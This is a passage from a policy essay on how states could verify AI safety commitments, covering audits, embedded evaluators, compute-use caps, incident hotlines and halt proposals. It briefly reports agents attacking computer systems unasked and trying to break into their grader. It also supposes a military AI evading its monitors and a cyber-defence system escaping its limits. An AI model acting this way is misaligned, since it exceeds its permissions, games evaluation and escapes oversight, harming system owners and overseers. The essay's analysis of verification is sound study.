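The easiest way to cheat is to choose a lenient auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may carry out the audits, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor might have helped design the controls under review, or might agree to a scope that leaves out major risks. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would profit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these questions open.

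Which systems an audit covers can matter more than how thoroughly it examines them. Suppose a ministry has 100 AI systems, five of which lack a required safeguard, and auditors have time to examine 20. If they pick the 20 at random and never miss a fault, they have a 68 per cent chance of finding at least one of the five. That is more than twice the 30 per cent that would deter lying about the costly practice in the small model. If the ministry picks the 20, it can leave out all five, and the chance of detection falls to zero. An agency that can't inspect the systems could still insist on random selection from a complete list, though it would have to trust that the list was complete.

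Even an honest certificate of process can mislead a rival that reads too much into it, because the certificate shows that a country looks for problems in its AI but gives little evidence of how dangerous that AI is.

### Evaluators with an employee's access

Outside auditors usually see what a company chooses to show them. In the September essay, Amodei proposes that every leading AI company instead give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei calls this the key step for making any promise to slow down verifiable, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place among a bank's staff.

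Anthropic committed to embedded evaluation and started with two organisations. It says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Evaluators will be able to watch models develop in training, follow decisions about them and talk to employees directly. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive this kind of access and would publish its risk assessments.

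The access makes lies harder to sustain, because a false report has to match what evaluators hear from staff every day. A company would struggle to hide the discussion behind a misleading public summary from an evaluator in the next office.

Joint evaluation doesn't shorten a 60-day wait or make any other practice less burdensome, but it could change how much a ministry values the practice. The sceptical military in the small model valued a precaution at only 2 because its generals thought loss of control unlikely. If evaluators working beside them documented several near misses, the generals might raise that value to 10, which would equal the precaution's burden and remove the reason to lie.

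Funding is a weak point because Anthropic will pay Accenture itself, even though it says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. The company can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

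Government funding wouldn't solve the problem for a military, since the same government would employ the evaluators and own the weapons. American policy already points towards that arrangement. Trump's national security memorandum of June 2026 places accountability for military AI in the chain of command instead of with external regulators (Council on Foreign Relations, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*). A separate executive order asks companies to give the government early access to their newest models and gives a central role to the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency (Breaking Defense, *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, 2026). A ministry could accept cleared evaluators from such an agency much more easily than foreign ones.

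Detection of a lie matters to a rival only if the finding is disclosed. Suppose embedded evaluators would notice a false report 80 per cent of the time, but their government would let them tell the international agency in only 30 per cent of those cases. The effective chance of detection is 0.8 × 0.3, or 24 per cent, which is too low to deter lying about the costly practice. A team that noticed only half of the false reports but could always tell the agency would do better.

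The agency could therefore certify the evaluators' right to report. It might require fixed terms of office, a separate budget, and a short, pre-agreed statement sent abroad each month. An evaluator could then signal a problem by withholding the statement, without revealing a secret. A determined government could still order its evaluators to send the statement, or run a secret project in a building they never enter. Even without such an order, evaluators who want their own country to win may not report a violation that keeps it ahead.

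### Verified disclosure of computing use

The AI Futures Project's proposal relies more on records of what the computers did. Larsen and Dean would have each AI company log every job on its chips, including who ran it and how many chip-hours it used. The company would convert different chips into a common unit, use AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs into capability work and everything else, and estimate how much computing power stood idle. It would then publish the shares, and an independent auditor would verify them. They give these two examples, whose percentages don't quite add up to 100.

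| Use of computing power | Before reallocation | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research and development | 64 | 19 |
| Serving customers | 19 | 51 |
| Checking for misuse | 4 | 11 |
| Other research and development, including safety | 4 | 11 |
| Idle | 7 | 7 |

Disclosure alone would not restrain a company, because it could truthfully publish the first column and carry on. Its main loss would be the information it gave away. The restraint comes from the second half of the proposal, which caps the share that goes to capability work. A cap of 15 per cent would force the example company to cut that work by about three quarters. Larsen and Dean expect such a cap to cause a year of delay. They think that is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up something more lasting.

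They also argue that anything that slows AI development must either reduce an input, such as computing power or labour, or impose a safeguard that makes developers use their inputs less efficiently. If so, a developer could always cheat by applying the rule to some of its computers and hiding the rest. A ministry that promised to keep its models' reasoning readable might train an unreadable model on chips it hadn't declared. Verified records would help expose that as well as a breach of the cap, so they could make cheating on several such rules more likely to be detected.

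It is hard to decide what counts as capability work. Larsen and Dean define it as computing that has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety, but admit that "it's hard to give a crisp definition". For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably improves both capabilities and safety. If the auditor counts this as capability work, the cap also limits safety research, but if it counts as safety work, the ministry can improve its weapons under that label. Larsen and Dean reply that the exact boundary matters little as long as nobody can use the exempt share in ways that greatly improve capabilities, but an auditor would have to judge that too.

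Small changes in labelling could undo much of the cap. Suppose a ministry has 100,000 chips and may use 15,000 for capability work. If it labels another 10,000 as "reliability testing" and uses them to improve its targeting models, 25 per cent of its chips are doing capability work. If it instead labels its declared chips correctly but hides another 20,000 and uses them only for capability work, the share is 35,000 of 120,000, or about 29 per cent.

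Outsiders have a better chance of finding undeclared chips than false labels, since large data centres need a lot of power and equipment. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of computing power among the things inspectors could verify now or in the near future. It also notes that few companies have enough computing power to develop the most advanced AI, which gives inspectors fewer places to watch. False labels are harder to detect because an auditor has to understand what each job was for.

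Larsen and Dean wrote their proposal for companies, whose auditors could read the logs. A military would want its own cleared auditors to read them and send only the final shares abroad. Daley warns that a rival could combine even such summaries with satellite images or data on power use to learn the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments. Daley wants monitoring to have "filterability", meaning that the inspected country can check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Engineers have proposed hardware that would prove how a country used its chips without revealing the details, but they have yet to build or thoroughly test much of it.

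Records of training would also miss some gains in capability. Daley points out that a reasoning model can gain new abilities by using more computing power when it answers, with no new training run. A ministry could keep to its cap and still strengthen its forces by giving deployed models more computing power for each answer. In the second column of the table, the computing power taken from capability research goes mostly to customers, and a military's equivalent of customers is its forces in the field.

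### Incident reports and the hotline

An agency could also certify that a country reports its accidents. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for talking about AI incidents, which they announced at the end of President Xi's state visit to Washington. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent had proposed the channel to Chinese officials in Manhattan and left chip export controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which use almost the same words apart from the American "SI" and the Chinese "AI". The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, though the Chinese statement gave few details (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

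A hotline doesn't limit capability or require inspectors, so a military could accept it easily. A government also has a good reason to use it honestly when a rival would notice the incident anyway. Suppose a country's cyber defence system escapes its limits and starts shutting down computers at a foreign port. If the government says nothing, the other country may take the accident for an attack and strike back. An early, honest call could prevent that.

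Amodei's September essay describes a commercial incident of this type. A large group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, and tried to break into the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet. A government whose agents did that would badly want its rivals to believe it was an accident.

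Countries have less reason to report incidents that stay inside a laboratory. If a military's AI evades its monitors on a closed network, the rival will probably never know. Reporting it would reveal a weakness, and perhaps how capable the system is, for little in return. The obvious way to cheat is then to say nothing, and it is hard to tell whether a country that reports nothing is hiding an incident or never noticed it. Even Anthropic, which was trying to find its own incidents, missed a set of transcripts containing one.

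A government could also attack on purpose and then call the hotline to blame a malfunction. The other side might ask for the system's logs, but even a government whose system did malfunction might refuse to share them, because they would expose military secrets. The hotline works best between governments that don't want a fight but fear misunderstanding each other.

An agency should be careful about judging countries by how many incidents they report, because a country with good monitoring will find more than one that hardly looks. If the agency withdrew certificates from countries that reported many incidents, it would give them a reason to stop looking. It could instead penalise countries for failing to report incidents that others later discovered.

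Daley considers a stronger kind of warning, in which countries declare large training runs before starting them. This agreement would be weaker than a cap on capability because development continues, but it would reduce the risk of surprise. Daley thinks countries might accept it if none of them expects a temporary lead to last. A country that expects to win outright would lose part of its advantage by giving warning.

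### A certificate in two parts

These designs suggest that the agency should certify less burdensome practices by themselves and require more burdensome ones only under limits that bind rivals equally and that each side can verify.

A country could hold a basic certificate without accepting a second, more demanding part. The basic certificate might cover realistic testing, random audits by a national office, removing access a system doesn't need for its task, and prompt calls about cross-border incidents. A military that takes the risks seriously would want most of these measures anyway. The demanding part might include long waiting periods and a cap on the computing power used for capability research.

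Mutual limits help because they can lower v, while verification raises q. In the small model, an honest state has a net loss of 18 from the costly practice, and inspectors must catch 30 per cent of lies for honesty to be the better choice. Suppose that v falls from 30 to 21 when the rival accepts the same limit, because part of the capability's value lay in keeping up. The net loss is then 9, and inspectors need to catch only 15 per cent of lies. They would still have to catch those lies before the extra capability became decisive.

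The separation also removes one motive to misreport. A state may understate how capable its models are when stricter rules apply only to stronger systems. If the basic practices impose little burden, the agency can apply them to every military AI system, and no state has to declare a capability level.

Sorting the practices would be difficult. Governments would call a practice burdensome if they wanted to avoid it, and easy if it mainly hampered their rivals. What militaries do voluntarily is better evidence than what their diplomats say. The United States accepted safer but heavier explosives in its aircraft bombs and refused them in its newest submarine warheads, so the same practice could belong in different parts for different weapons. The agency would also have to review the list regularly, because an easy practice such as human approval of targets can become burdensome as systems improve.

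The demanding part would in effect be an arms-control agreement. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report that analyses several possible agreements, argues that their political feasibility can depend on how well states can tell whether others comply. The agency would therefore need to know both how burdensome each requirement is and whether compliance can be verified. A cap on computing power is burdensome but can be checked from physical evidence, so it could go in the demanding part. A rule against using a new model to improve later ones is also burdensome, but a violation would leave no trace in the finished model. The agency would have to verify compliance through records of computing use or leave the rule out, even if it would reduce the danger more than the cap.

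### If only a halt is safe

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation concerned with the risk of human extinction from AI, would rely almost entirely on the demanding part. It believes that safety now requires halting development, and has drafted an international agreement to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until people can do so safely. It concedes that this would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but considers a race to superintelligence worse. Larsen and Dean list the institute's plan among the more lasting arrangements that governments could set up during the year their cap would gain.

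The institute thinks the basic certificate does almost nothing about the main danger. Good testing and a hotline might prevent an accident with a present-day weapon, but they wouldn't keep a superintelligent system under control. The certificate might even do harm if it persuaded the public that governments had dealt with the problem. Amodei believes people can build powerful AI safely if they go slowly enough at the most dangerous stage, and he sees the White House accord and the hotline as useful steps. Someone who agrees with him can value both the basic certificate and the demanding one.

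The small model shows how much the institute's agreement depends on governments sharing its fears, though the model can't settle this disagreement. A government would see an enormous benefit in giving up superintelligence if it expected the technology to kill its citizens, but an enormous loss if it expected the technology to win wars. Good verification would matter most between governments that believe in the danger but don't trust each other. A government that doesn't believe in the danger would probably refuse to sign.

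People who share the institute's fears might want the agency to withdraw basic certificates from countries that refuse to negotiate the demanding part. That would stop governments from signing the easy part and calling the problem solved. But a country would then have to accept limits on capability to keep its basic certificate, so the basic practices would no longer be easy to accept. Some states would leave, and others might sign limits they planned to break.

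Governments could work on verification without requiring it for the basic certificate. Daley suggests that they test monitoring methods together before they start bargaining, as scientists did for the treaty banning all nuclear tests. That work took two decades, and Daley thinks AI needs short cycles that governments can revise as they go. Countries could join these tests without limiting their AI. For example, rivals could try to hide a practice training run from each other's monitors and measure how much secret information the monitoring revealed.
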